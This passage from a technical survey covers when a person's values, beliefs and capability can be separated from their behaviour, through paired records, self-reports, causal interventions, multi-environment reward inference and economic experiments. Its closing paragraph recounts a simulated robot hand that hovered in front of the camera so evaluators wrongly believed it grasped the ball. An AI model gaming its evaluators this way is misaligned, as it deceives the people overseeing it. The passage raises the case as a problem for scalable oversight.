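For many purposes, it would be enough to separate a person's wants from everything else, without separating the wants from each other. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) calls this block identifiability. A learner has identified a block c if its version ĉ equals h(c) for some one-to-one function h, so that ĉ contains all the information in c and nothing else.

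In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) studied pairs of records in which a random selection of factors changes and the rest stay the same. They proved that a learner can recover every factor separately if it knows how many change, even if it doesn't know which. The theorem requires that the factors be independent and that a smooth, reversible rule produce the records from them. For every factor, it must also be possible to draw two pairs whose sets of shared factors have only that one in common. For example, if one pair shares value and belief and another shares value and capability, the two pairs together single out value.

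Two records of the same person on different evenings rarely have that variety. The person's belief about the dish and their attention may change between the records, but most of what they want stays the same. The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues fit this case better, because in them one block of factors never changes and the factors may depend on each other. Each of the remaining factors must change in some pairs, but not necessarily alone.

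The learner is trained to find a representation that is the same for both records in a pair. A coordinate that always matches can't depend on anything that sometimes differs between the two records. A constant representation would also match, so the learner must spread its representation out as much as possible, which forces it to keep everything the two records share.

In simulations with five constant factors and five changing ones, the representation accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the constant factors on average. It accounted for only 7% of the variation in the changing factors when all the factors were independent, but 80% when the constant factors influenced the changing ones. In the second case, the constant factors themselves carried information about the changing ones, so the 80% doesn't indicate a learning error. Likewise, a probe could predict a person's beliefs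 quite well from a block that contained only values.

Trained networks don't always keep everything that two records share. von Kügelgen and colleagues also used pictures of seven kinds of object and made pairs by cropping the same picture in different ways. With small crops, the representation recovered the background colour perfectly but identified the object 14% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers also distorted the colours, it identified the object every time. The network had probably relied on the easiest feature to match. A network that compares two records of one person could likewise rely on their home address.

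In the dish example, the reliable, keen person has β = 2, v = 4 and c = 1, so the log-odds of going are 2(4p − 1) = 8p − 2. The belief p changes from evening to evening, while the 8 and the 2 stay the same. A learner that recovered the block perfectly could store these two numbers, or their sum and difference, 10 and 6. Both versions identify the block, because each contains exactly the information in v and β. But neither contains the value v = 4 itself. To get it from 8 and 2, someone has to know that 8 is βv and 2 is β, and divide 8 by 2.

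The block includes reliability because it is as constant as the value, and it includes anything else about a person that lasts. On every walk, Alice discounts delayed rewards steeply, just as she wants to eat at the vegetarian café. If someone has confused two tram routes for years, that false belief is present in every record of their behaviour. Wants that come and go, such as hunger, fall outside the block. The learner therefore recovers something closer to a person's lasting character than to their values, and an assistant that acted on it as if it were a set of values would treat every old habit as something the person wants.

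To remove skills and lasting beliefs from the block, the learner needs pairs in which skills and beliefs change but values don't. Education and practice change both, but they take months or years, during which values may change too. The learner could instead pair different people who want the same things. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses what a learner can recover from pairs that someone has matched on a factor or ranked by it. To match people by what they want, someone would already have to know how much each person wanted the dish.

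### What self-reports add

The easiest way to find out how much someone wants a dish is to ask in a survey, and the answer can serve as the auxiliary variable u. But the answer to "How likely are you to go?" depends on both value and belief, so it has the same problem as sorting people by how often they go. A question about enjoyment alone avoids this, but then u shifts only the value, and the theorem needs every factor to shift. The analyst would have to ask separately about enjoyment, supply and something that reveals capability, and hope that each answer depended on only one factor.

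*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) makes the more natural assumption that the factors z cause the answers y. In its model, the record is x = g(z), where g is one-to-one, and the answers are y = Γz + noise, where the matrix Γ contains the weight of each factor in each answer. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the noise must be independent of them and average zero.

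When there are as many questions as factors, this works because predicting the answers undoes the nonlinear rule. The record determines z and the noise averages out, so the best prediction of the answers from the record is Γz, which consists of weighted sums of the independent factors. Ordinary linear independent component analysis can then recover the factors from these sums, up to order and scale.

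For value, belief and capability, this takes three questions instead of seven settings. An answer about enjoyment can depend partly on belief, as long as the questions weight the factors differently enough for Γ to be invertible. Ahuja and colleagues also prove a version for a single question, but it needs much stronger assumptions about the factors and the rule. In their experiments, training a network to predict the labels and then applying linear analysis could recover the factors even with fewer labels than factors.

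This saving requires the factors to be independent across the whole population, not just within a country or an age group. That assumption fails if keener people tend to be more hopeful. A second problem arises if the people who most want a doughnut are the most embarrassed to admit it. The error in their answers then depends on the value, so the best prediction of the answers is no longer a weighted sum of the true factors.

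A weaker approach treats the answers as a second view of the person. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second observation produced from the same factors by a different nonlinear rule, with some random disturbance. The answers don't have to be accurate or linear, but they must reflect the same wants that guide the person's choices, and the disturbance must not be a lasting trait that also affects behaviour. For example, someone who wants to seem healthy may both claim to prefer salad and order it when colleagues are watching. The two views would agree, so a learner could infer that the person likes salad even if they don't.

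Self-reports are more dependable for naming a factor that the learner has already separated. If one recovered factor rises with people's stated enjoyment of the dish and the others don't, it is probably the value, and the answers show which end of the scale means wanting the dish more. Individual answers can be quite inaccurate as long as people who want the dish more tend to say so. Behaviour can't confirm that they do, so this is still a normative assumption. Anyone who gives a language model a written description of a person's values relies on a similar assumption.

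## What do interventions make identifiable?

In the wishful-thinking example, where each person's belief is b = 0.5v + e, auxiliary variables let a learner recover the value v but only the leftover part e of the belief. Causal representation learning allows the factors to influence one another. It aims to recover v and b themselves, along with a causal graph in which an arrow from v to b means that the value influences the belief.

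Ordinary records of behaviour aren't enough for this. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) points out that the independent parts, here v and e, explain such records just as well, with a graph that has no arrows. Telling the two explanations apart requires interventions.

### Hard and soft interventions

An intervention changes how one factor arises and leaves everything else unchanged, including the rule that turns factors into behaviour. Suppose the restaurant phones people to tell them how likely it is to have the dish. If it picks each person's figure at random and people believe it completely, keen people end up no more hopeful than anyone else. This is a hard (or perfect) intervention on belief, because it removes every other factor's influence on belief. A do-intervention is a hard intervention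 that sets the factor to the same level for everyone, for example by showing each person the dish. If the call only makes people somewhat more hopeful, and keen people are still more hopeful than the rest, the intervention is soft.

The analyst may know which factor changed (a known target) or only that something did (an unknown target). Paired data show what the same person does with and without the call, all else equal. Unpaired data come from different groups, only one of which got the call. The theorems below all hold with unpaired data and unknown targets. Whether anyone can change a single factor in a person is a separate question.

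### Subtracting one dataset from another

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, worked out the case in which each factor is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and each observation is a weighted sum of the factors. Suppose v and e are independent standard Gaussians. Apart from a constant, the log-density of v and b is then −½ times

v² + (b − 0.5v)²,

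with one squared term for each factor. The analyst sees only two scores, x₁ = v + b and x₂ = v + 2b, and doesn't know these formulas. But the variances and covariance of the scores are enough to calculate the same quantity in terms of the scores. It comes to 8x₁² − 10x₁x₂ + 3.25x₂².

Now an intervention doubles the standard deviation of the value. The first term shrinks to v²/4, and the new data give 5x₁² − 7x₁x₂ + 2.5x₂². Subtracting this from the original leaves

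3x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + 0.75x₂² = 0.75(2x₁ − x₂)².

The belief's term cancels because the intervention didn't affect it. This leaves the square of a single weighted sum, 2x₁ − x₂, which is the value v.

Next, a hard intervention replaces each person's belief with a random draw from a standard Gaussian. The data now give 5x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 2x₂², and subtracting this from the original leaves 3x₁² − 4x₁x₂ + 1.25x₂². That isn't a multiple of the square of any weighted sum, so the analyst can infer that the changed factor had a cause. The intervention removes that cause's influence, so the belief is the weighted sum uncorrelated with v in the new data, which is x₂ − x₁. In the original data, the sum uncorrelated with v is 1.5x₂ − 2x₁, which is e. The two sums differ, so the value must influence the belief. The analyst can work this out without knowing which factor either intervention changed.

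Squires and colleagues prove that one hard intervention on each factor, together with ordinary data, is enough to identify any number of factors. In the worst case, anything less is not enough. If the analyst has only the intervention on v, an explanation with no arrow between v and e fits both datasets exactly. Soft interventions reveal only which factors are upstream of which, not the factors themselves.

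### When the rule is not a weighted sum

The subtraction also works when the scores are complicated functions of the factors. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth one-to-one rule. The unknown rule contributes the same amount to a record's log-density before and after the intervention, so that contribution cancels and the difference is still 0.75v². The learner then searches for a representation in which every such difference has this quadratic form.

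In exchange, the factors must be Gaussian and influence one another linearly, and the analyst must know which dataset is the ordinary one. The paper also shows by counterexample that several of its conditions are necessary. Under such a general rule, neither do-interventions nor interventions that change only a factor's noise are enough. For example, a leaflet that makes everyone more hopeful by the same amount changes e but leaves the wishful-thinking term 0.5v in place. If all the interventions are of this kind, any causal graph fits the data.

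*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) does use do-interventions, but it requires the rule that turns factors into observations to be a polynomial. It makes no assumption about how the factors influence one another, so wanting and hoping could reinforce each other in a loop. The learner first looks for numbers that reproduce the observations through a polynomial of the same degree. These numbers can only be weighted sums of the true factors, plus a constant. For instance, if the rule has degree two and one of the numbers contained the square of a factor, squaring that number would produce a fourth power, which exceeds the rule's degree. A do-intervention then holds one factor constant while the others vary, so the only weighted sum that stays constant in that dataset is the factor itself.

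The log-odds β(pv − c) from the restaurant example are a polynomial in reliability, belief and value, but they don't meet the theorem's main condition, which requires the observations to carry separate information about every product of the factors up to the degree of the rule. For three factors and degree three, that takes at least 20 observations, and the products include terms such as v³ that never appear in the logit rule. Ahuja and colleagues also give a version that needs fewer observations when the polynomial has few terms.

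von Kügelgen and colleagues restrict neither the rule, beyond smoothness and being one-to-one, nor the form of the influences. They ask instead for two different hard interventions on each factor, and the analyst must know which datasets form a pair with the same target. The ratio of a record's probability densities in the two datasets depends only on the factor that changed. Any other representation that fits must have a factor of its own that accounts for this ratio, so that factor must be a function of the true one. With only two factors, one hard intervention on each is enough if the analyst also has ordinary data and the distributions don't happen to match in a very particular way.

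This generality means that the learner recovers each factor only up to an arbitrary smooth stretching, which may also reverse it. The three diners who valued the dish at 2.5, 4 and 6 trips across town might come out at 1, 2 and 10. That preserves their order, but an assistant could no longer work out whether the dish was worth the trip to any of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that further interventional data can't remove this ambiguity. An analyst can still identify how strongly one factor influences another, if that strength is measured by how far the distribution would shift if the arrow between them were cut. The analyst could therefore say how strong wishful thinking is without a unit for wishes or beliefs.

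### Changes that affect several factors at once

Few real events change one factor and nothing else. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow each environment to change several unknown factors, through soft or hard interventions. They assume that each factor is a smooth function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the environments differ in enough independent ways. If the only factors are a value and a belief it influences, these conditions require eight environments.

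They recover the whole causal graph, but a learned factor may still contain any direct cause that also directly influences everything the factor influences. In the wishful-thinking example, the value meets this condition automatically because the belief influences no other factor. The learned belief may therefore mix belief and value, while the learned value depends on the value alone. If people instead come to like what they can easily get, the belief influences the value, and the learned value may contain the belief. The analyst could tell from the graph that this mixing is possible, but not how to undo it.

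Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, reach the same degree of recovery with fewer environments by assuming that everything is linear and that at most one noise term is Gaussian. They need at least as many environments as factors, and the strengths of the influences must vary enough between environments.

| Result | How factors influence one another | Rule from factors to observations | Data needed | What the learner recovers |
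|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linearly | Linear | Ordinary data and one hard intervention per factor | Graph and factors, up to order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linearly | Linear | Ordinary data and one soft intervention per factor, not on noise alone | Which factors lie upstream of which |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linearly, with Gaussian noise | Any smooth one-to-one rule | Ordinary data and one hard intervention per factor | Graph and factors, up to order and scale |
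| Ahuja and colleagues | In any way, including loops | Polynomial | Ordinary data and one do-intervention per factor | Factors, up to order, shift and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | In any way without loops | Any smooth one-to-one rule | Two hard interventions per factor, in known pairs | Graph and factors, up to order and stretching |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinearly, with added Gaussian noise | Any smooth one-to-one rule | Many environments, with any targets | Graph, and factors mixed with some of their causes |
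| Chen and colleagues | Linearly, with non-Gaussian noise | Linear | At least as many environments as factors | Graph, and factors mixed with some of their causes |

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that many of these proofs, and those for auxiliary variables, rest on the same quantity. In their framework, an attribute a, such as a country or an intervention, determines the distribution of the latent concepts c, and the concepts produce the observations by a rule that is the same for every attribute. The "attribute potential" is

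log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀),

where a₀ is a reference attribute. In the linear example, doubling the spread of the value gives a potential of 0.375v² minus a constant. If two models produce the same observations under every attribute in the data, some one-to-one map must turn the concepts of one into the concepts of the other while preserving all the potentials. The factors are identifiable if the only such maps are harmless ones. To rule out the harmful maps, an analyst still needs the specific assumptions of the earlier theorems, so the framework doesn't make identification any cheaper.

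It adds a condition for extrapolation. Suppose the data cover people who got only a free taste of the dish, people who got only the phone call, and people who got neither. Two models that agree on all three groups must also agree on people who get both, as long as the potentials of the taste and the call add up in both models. If the taste and the call may interact, the models can fit all the data and still disagree about people who get both.

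*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) avoids interventions by assuming that each factor has only a few levels and affects only some of the observations. Under further conditions, ordinary data then determine the factors up to relabelling, even if the observations are yes-or-no answers. The stretching ambiguity does not arise, because a factor with two levels has no continuous scale to stretch. The paper applies the method to educational assessments, which suit it because a student has either mastered a skill or not, and a question can draw on only a few skills. Everyday choices suit it less well, because reliability affects all of them.

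### How the theorems fare in tests

Most of the evidence comes from simulations that satisfy the assumptions. Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish ordinary records from those produced under interventions. With five factors, the learned factors had an average correlation with the true ones of 0.97 when there were 20 observed variables and 0.99 when there were 100. A standard variational autoencoder scored 0.48 and 0.59. On computer-drawn images of up to ten balls, with each ball's coordinates as the factors, the network scored between 0.87 and 0.94. But when interventions didn't shift a factor's average, training often failed to find the best solution, although the theorem still guarantees that one exists.

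Factors can be recovered much less accurately when an assumption fails. Ahuja and colleagues got average correlations of at least 0.95 with one do-intervention per factor when the rule was a polynomial. Their images of two balls don't follow a polynomial, and one do-intervention per factor gave only 0.33 to 0.43 on them. Five per factor raised this to between 0.77 and 0.88, and using up to nine improved it little further.

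Squires and colleagues came closest to studying a real physical system. They used data on gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells carrying different mutations of one gene, and treated each mutation as an intervention on the cell's hidden state. Nobody knows the true factors inside a cell, so the researchers fitted their model to ten mutations and 100 genes, took the fitted model as the truth, and generated new data from it. Their method recovered this model from samples of one million to 100 million. The method can therefore work with realistic numbers, given far more data than the experiment supplied. The test can't show that a real mutation changes only one hidden factor, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulated mutations.

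### One person in several environments

In all these theorems, the factors change, while the rule that turns them into observations is unknown and fixed. Researchers who infer rewards instead assume a rule for choosing, hold the person's values fixed and change the world around the person.

The person who rode the tram to a restaurant on 71% of evenings took the bus to a park on the others. Let t be the pleasure of the tram ride and m the extra value of the restaurant over the park. With a discount factor of 0.9, the log-odds of taking the tram are t + 0.9m. The 71% rate means that this sum equals 0.9, which many combinations of t and m satisfy. After the tram and the bus swap destinations, the log-odds are t − 0.9m, which gives a second equation. If the person now takes the tram 29% of the time, t = 0 and m = 1, so they want the meal. If they take it 94% of the time, t = 1.8 and m = −1,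 so they enjoy the ride and would rather end up at the park.

The same counting works on a larger scale. Reward shaping leaves one free number per state in each environment. For two environments with ten states and two actions, a false reward has to satisfy 20 equations in 20 unknowns to fit the behaviour in both. Adding the same constant to every reward always satisfies them, and if the environments differ enough, no other change does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao et al., 2021) also covers learning a reward from optimal behaviour under two discount factors, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) studies several experts instead of one.

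Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguities that no experiment can remove, such as the reward's scale, from those that remain only because the observer has seen too few environments. They prove that a small number of well-chosen environments can remove the second kind. Raising the tram fare would not help, because it would lower the log-odds by the same amount under every explanation. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not determine the reward well enough for another. In its example of two layouts, lessons in only one of them produce a reward that works in both.

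Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it receives demonstrations. It first cycles through all the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then selects those where demonstrations would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed in their experiments. They also prove a guarantee on how well the learned reward transfers to any environment. The guarantee improves with more data at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

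People also act in many different environments in ordinary life. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. They believe it is the largest published application of reward inference, and it improved route quality by 16–24%.

The tram calculation assumes that the person knows the routes, and a second environment may not reveal that they don't. The rider who wanted the park but confused the routes, with m = −1 and t = 0, took the tram 71% of the time both before the swap and after learning the new routes. An observer who assumes that this person knew the routes all along will solve the two equations and get a unique but wrong answer, t = 0.9 and m = 0, which would mean that the person enjoys trams and doesn't care about the destination.

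The assumption about rationality matters just as much. Amin and Singh assume that the person chooses optimally, and the tram calculation assumes the softmax rule with a known discount factor. Extra environments can at least show that such an assumption is wrong. Suppose Alice, who discounts hyperbolically with k = 4 per hour, values a doughnut at 0.5 and a café meal at 1. Offered a doughnut now or the meal in half an hour, she takes the doughnut, because the delay reduces the meal's value to 0.33. If both come an hour later, the doughnut is worth 0.10 and the meal 0.14, so she chooses the meal. With a constant discount factor, the extra hour would reduce the value of both options in the same proportion, so no reward could explain both choices. The observer learns that Alice's discount factor isn't constant, but not which choice reflects what she wants. More environments couldn't settle that,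 because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes the observer knows her behaviour in every possible situation.

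## Can an experiment on people change one factor and leave the others alone?

The theorems about interventions assume that someone can change one factor in a person and nothing else. In the restaurant example, where the log-odds of going are β(pv − c), such changes would be enough to tell apart the three diners who each went out on 88% of evenings.

Raising the cost of the trip by one unit lowers the log-odds by β, so watching the person at two costs reveals β, and the original record then gives the product pv. But the first and third diners both have β = 2 and pv = 2, so they behave identically at every cost. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the belief. If the restaurant promises to keep a portion for the person, and the person believes the promise completely, then p = 1 and the log-odds are β(v − c).

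| The person | Log-odds at cost 1 | Log-odds at cost 3 | β | v | Original p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, unsure of supply, keen | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Erratic, unsure of supply, very keen | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Reliable, confident of supply, mildly keen | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The gap between the two log-odds is 2β, so half the gap is β. Dividing the first log-odds by β and adding the cost of 1 gives v. The old record, β(pv − 1) = 2, then gives p = (1 + 2/β)/v.

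The observer needs to watch for many evenings, because log-odds of 6 mean that the first person stays at home about one evening in 400. The observer would learn more from each choice if the costs were closer to what the dish is worth.

### When the promise makes the dish more attractive

Suppose the promise also makes the first person look forward to the dish, so that its value rises from 4 to 5. The log-odds are now 8 and 4, and the same arithmetic gives β = 2, v = 5 and p = 0.4. These values of v and p are wrong for the original choices, when the person valued the dish at 4 and believed the chance of finding it was 0.5. The data give no sign of the error, because three unknowns can fit three measurements exactly.

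Promising other probabilities would help a little. Suppose the restaurant offers a 75% chance instead. If the person believes this and v is always 5, the log-odds at cost 1 are 5.5. If v actually rises steadily with the belief, from 4 at p = 0.5 to 5 at p = 1, then v is 4.5 at p = 0.75 and the log-odds are 4.75. The observer would see that the log-odds weren't 5.5 but couldn't tell whether the value or the belief was responsible, because someone who always values the dish at 5 but believes 67.5% when told 75% also has log-odds of 4.75.

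The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have a theory of why expectations might change values. They propose that people feel gains and losses relative to what they recently expected, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Someone who expects to have a thing would feel its absence as a loss, so they would want it more. They call this the attachment effect.

In *Expectations as Endowments*, Ericson and Fuster (2011) tested whether people value an item more when they expect to keep it. They gave people a university mug and asked the lowest price at which they would sell it. One group had an 80% chance of keeping the mug whatever price they named and a 10% chance of losing it for nothing. The other group had a 10% chance of keeping it and an 80% chance of losing it. In both groups, the price counted only in the remaining 10% of cases. The group that expected to keep the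 mug valued it 20–30% more.

The original evidence was weaker than that figure suggests. *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung, 2022) reports that the difference was $0.38, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). It became significant only after a change of scale and an adjustment for how much people valued a pen. But a much larger replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues found a difference of $0.95 (p = 0.005), so the effect is probably real, at least for mugs.

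The same theory implies that changing the cost isn't safe either. A buyer who has come to expect a high price feels less of a loss when paying it, and so will pay more. Rutledge and his co-authors tested the corresponding prediction for sellers, that they ask for less if they had expected to sell at a high price. Participants faced a 90% chance of a forced sale, at either 0.10 or 6 Australian dollars. Asking prices differed in the predicted direction by between 0.79 and 2.06 dollars, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even a small effect, if it exists, would make the calculation for the dish wrong. Suppose the first person gets used to the cost of 3 and will then pay half a unit more. The second log-odds are then 3 instead of 2, and the method returns three wrong values, β = 1.5, v = 5 and p = 0.47.

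In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the value depends on expectations from the recent past, so it changes later than the belief does. An experiment may therefore be able to separate the two by recording the person's choice immediately after the promise, when the belief has changed but the value hasn't. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, argues that a probability has to "sink in" before it affects values, which could explain why two theoretically equivalent experiments had given conflicting results. Heffetz let participants see the probabilities play out repeatedly. This brought behaviour closer to the theory's predictions in two experiments on swapping items, with 480 people in total, but not in two experiments on how hard people work.

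One choice gives very little information about log-odds. Measuring them takes many evenings, and by then the person will have absorbed the promise. The observer could instead watch many people once each, but would have to assume that they all have the same β, p and v.

### What information does to people

Economists already run experiments of this kind. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) describes the usual design, in which random assignment determines what information a person sees, the information changes a belief, and the belief changes an action. The aim is to measure the effect of the belief on the action. For the dish, raising p by 0.1 raises the log-odds by 0.1βv, so the effect per unit of p is βv, which is 8, 6 and 5 for the three diners. Even a flawless information experiment therefore measures value multiplied by capability, and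 the observer still needs a change in cost to separate them.

People also tend to accept only part of what they hear. In the standard description, which Balla-Elliott uses too, the new belief is

old belief + α × (information − old belief),

where α is the person's learning rate. If the first diner has α = 0.8, the promise raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of 1. An observer who assumed it was 1 would calculate v = 3.6. For this reason researchers usually ask people for their beliefs both before and after.

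A less obvious problem is that information changes beliefs least in the people whose behaviour depends on them most. A homeowner who is about to refinance has probably looked up house prices already, so another forecast barely changes what they believe. The standard estimates weight each person in proportion to how far their belief moved. For example, suppose that a one-unit change in belief changes behaviour by 4 units in half the participants and by 1 unit in the other half, and that the same information moves beliefs by 0.2 units in the first group and 0.8 in the second. The average effect of a one-unit change is 2.5, but the standard estimate is 1.6. Balla-Elliott proposes an estimator without this weighting and applies it to six published studies, on subjects from housing investment to joining a protest. The average effect was larger than the standard estimate in five of them and more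 than twice as large in two.

People's interest in the information can distort results in a similar way. In *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), participants first said what information about COVID-19 vaccines they wanted. The researchers then randomly gave some of them what they had chosen and others something they hadn't. Studying only the people who got what they chose would not have shown how people respond to information they would rather skip.

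None of this guarantees that the information affects behaviour only through the belief that the researchers measured. A partial check is to see whether people whose belief didn't move still changed their behaviour, beyond any general drift in everyone's answers. This would detect a promise that makes everybody hungry, including those who already knew that the dish was available. It would miss the attachment effect, in which the value rises only when the belief does.

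The information may also change beliefs that the experiment doesn't measure. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) treats a belief as a probability distribution and notes that an experiment measures only some of its features. One of its examples is a study that showed American households a recession forecast from either an optimist or a pessimist. A household that saw the pessimist's forecast might also have begun to worry about a family member's job, and cut its spending for that reason.

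This matters when researchers treat whatever the measured beliefs can't explain as a preference. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, told students facts about people who had taken various majors and recorded how the students revised their expectations. According to the study's abstract, expected earnings and perceived ability both affected the choice of major, but differences in taste mattered most. "Taste" in such a model may still include beliefs. Hansen, Kuhn and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Differences in Choice of Educational Field*, surveyed almost 20,000 college applicants, who expected majors with more women to bring lower earnings but more satisfaction and a better chance of finding a partner and having children. If researchers measured only expected earnings and ability, their model would attribute the effects of those other expectations to taste.

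### Changing what people want, or how well they choose

An experimenter can change how much people value an outcome by attaching a reward or a penalty to it, but a penalty can also change what they believe. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked people to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Across five experiments with 1,714 participants, people were worse at recognising the patterns that meant something bad, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. An experimenter who used shocks to make an outcome less attractive would therefore also make people less inclined to believe that it was coming.

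The bias disappeared when the patterns meant a monetary gain. Rewards are therefore the best candidate for a factor that can be changed without affecting the others, although the result comes from a pattern-recognition task and may not hold for a dish someone has craved all week. A cash bonus for going to the restaurant is also equivalent to a lower cost of going. It changes the total payoff by a known amount without changing how much the person wants the dish, so on its own it reveals β and pv but not v.

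Capability is harder to change on purpose. Paying people to be accurate is one option, but Engelmann and colleagues found that higher payments reduced wishful thinking only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. Time pressure is another. The logit rule gives a way to test whether such an intervention changes only β. Before the promise, the first diner is indifferent at a cost of 2, where pv − c is zero. Halving β halves every log-odds but leaves that point at 2. If time pressure moves the point to 1.5, it has changed something else too, perhaps by making the person fall back on a habit of staying in. Decision aids could fail the same test, since an app that helps someone plan an evening may also remind them how often the dish sells out.

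Practice improves choices more slowly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who samples many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In the paper's model, the person's reward function is fixed and only their estimate of it improves. But watching thrillers might also give someone a taste for them, and the record of what they watched could look the same.

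### Forcing failures to expose a bias

A person may also misread their own experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an AI system could notice this. They use a bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with unknown success rates. For example, a user might choose between four restaurants, each of which has the dish on some fraction of evenings. The user keeps a probability distribution over each restaurant's rate and updates it by Bayes' rule after every visit. Before each visit, the user draws one rate for each restaurant from these distributions and goes to the restaurant with the highest draw. The AI system sees where the user goes, but not whether they get the dish.

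Suppose the user registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability w, whatever they were expecting. Biechy and colleagues call this a static bias. A restaurant with a true rate of μ then appears to have the rate

uμ + w(1 − μ).

In one of their simulations, u = 0.75 and w = 0.15, so true rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35 appear to the biased user to be 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. An unbiased user in a town where these apparent rates are the true ones would register successes at each restaurant as often as the biased user does. If the two users start with the same beliefs, their beliefs and choices therefore develop with the same probabilities, and Biechy and colleagues prove that the two are indistinguishable over any number of visits. In another simulation, u = 0.3 and w = 0.8, which reverses the order of the restaurants. That user comes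 to favour the restaurant that has the dish least often, and an observer would naturally take that restaurant to be the best.

Confirmation bias works differently, because it depends on what the user already believes. The surer they are that a restaurant is good, the more likely they are to register a failure as a success. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for some starting beliefs, such a user may stay with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 users got stuck this way. Nobody has yet proved whether choices alone could reveal this bias.

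An observer who can make a restaurant fail can find out whether a user is biased. In the main simulation, the user begins with an average estimate of 0.83 for one restaurant, and of 0.33 and 0.38 for the alternatives. After 16 forced failures in a row, an unbiased user's estimate has fallen to 0.23, so they will probably go elsewhere. A biased user who registered all 16 as successes has an estimate of 0.95 and goes back. The next choice is enough to classify users correctly 95% of the time. The theorem guarantees any desired accuracy after enough failures, provided the user starts out sufficiently confident, though its bound for this case is a conservative 260 failures.

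The method can fail completely when the bias is static. If w = 0, the user sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for a success. Biased and unbiased users then register every forced failure identically, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can tell them apart. Forced successes should work better, since only the unbiased user would register all of them. The observer therefore needs some idea of the bias before choosing an experiment to detect it.

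A bigger limitation is that the model assumes the user values only the dish. A person who loved the dining room would also keep coming back through 16 failures, and the test would label them biased. The experiment can therefore separate a bias from the user's surroundings, but not from the user's values. Biechy and colleagues don't recommend trying it on unsuspecting people. They say that so many failures would drive real users away and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

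Qwen3-4B, a small language model, also served as the observer. It did no better than guessing when it saw only the choices, as the theorem requires. When it also saw a log of the forced failures, its yes-or-no verdicts levelled off at 68% accuracy. Its confidence scores were more informative, and at best they ranked a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time.

### Knowing the beliefs instead of changing them

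If the observer knows what a person believes, the observer may not need to intervene. Suppose the first diner thinks the chance of finding the dish is 0.5 on some evenings and 0.8 on others, and says so. At a cost of 1, the log-odds are 2 and 4.4. Dividing the difference of 2.4 by the difference in belief gives βv = 8. Since 8 × 0.5 − β = 2, the observer can work out that β is 2 and v is 4 without using a promise or a second cost.

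The answer depends heavily on the reports. If the person reports 0.7 on evenings when they are acting on 0.8, the same calculation gives β = 4 and v = 3. The value must also be the same on hopeful and doubtful evenings, so the attachment effect is as much of a problem here as it was for the promise.

Patnaik, Venator and colleagues take this approach to the choice of college major in *The Role of Heterogeneous Risk Preferences, Discount Rates, and Earnings Expectations*. They combine students' stated beliefs about future earnings with survey measures of their attitudes to risk and delay. This lets them distinguish a student who thinks a career is risky from one who dislikes risk.

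*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes something similar for people who rate the behaviour of AI systems. In a well-known case, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and the evaluators approved. A developer who knew that they believed this could attribute their approval to grasping, which they wanted, rather than to hovering.

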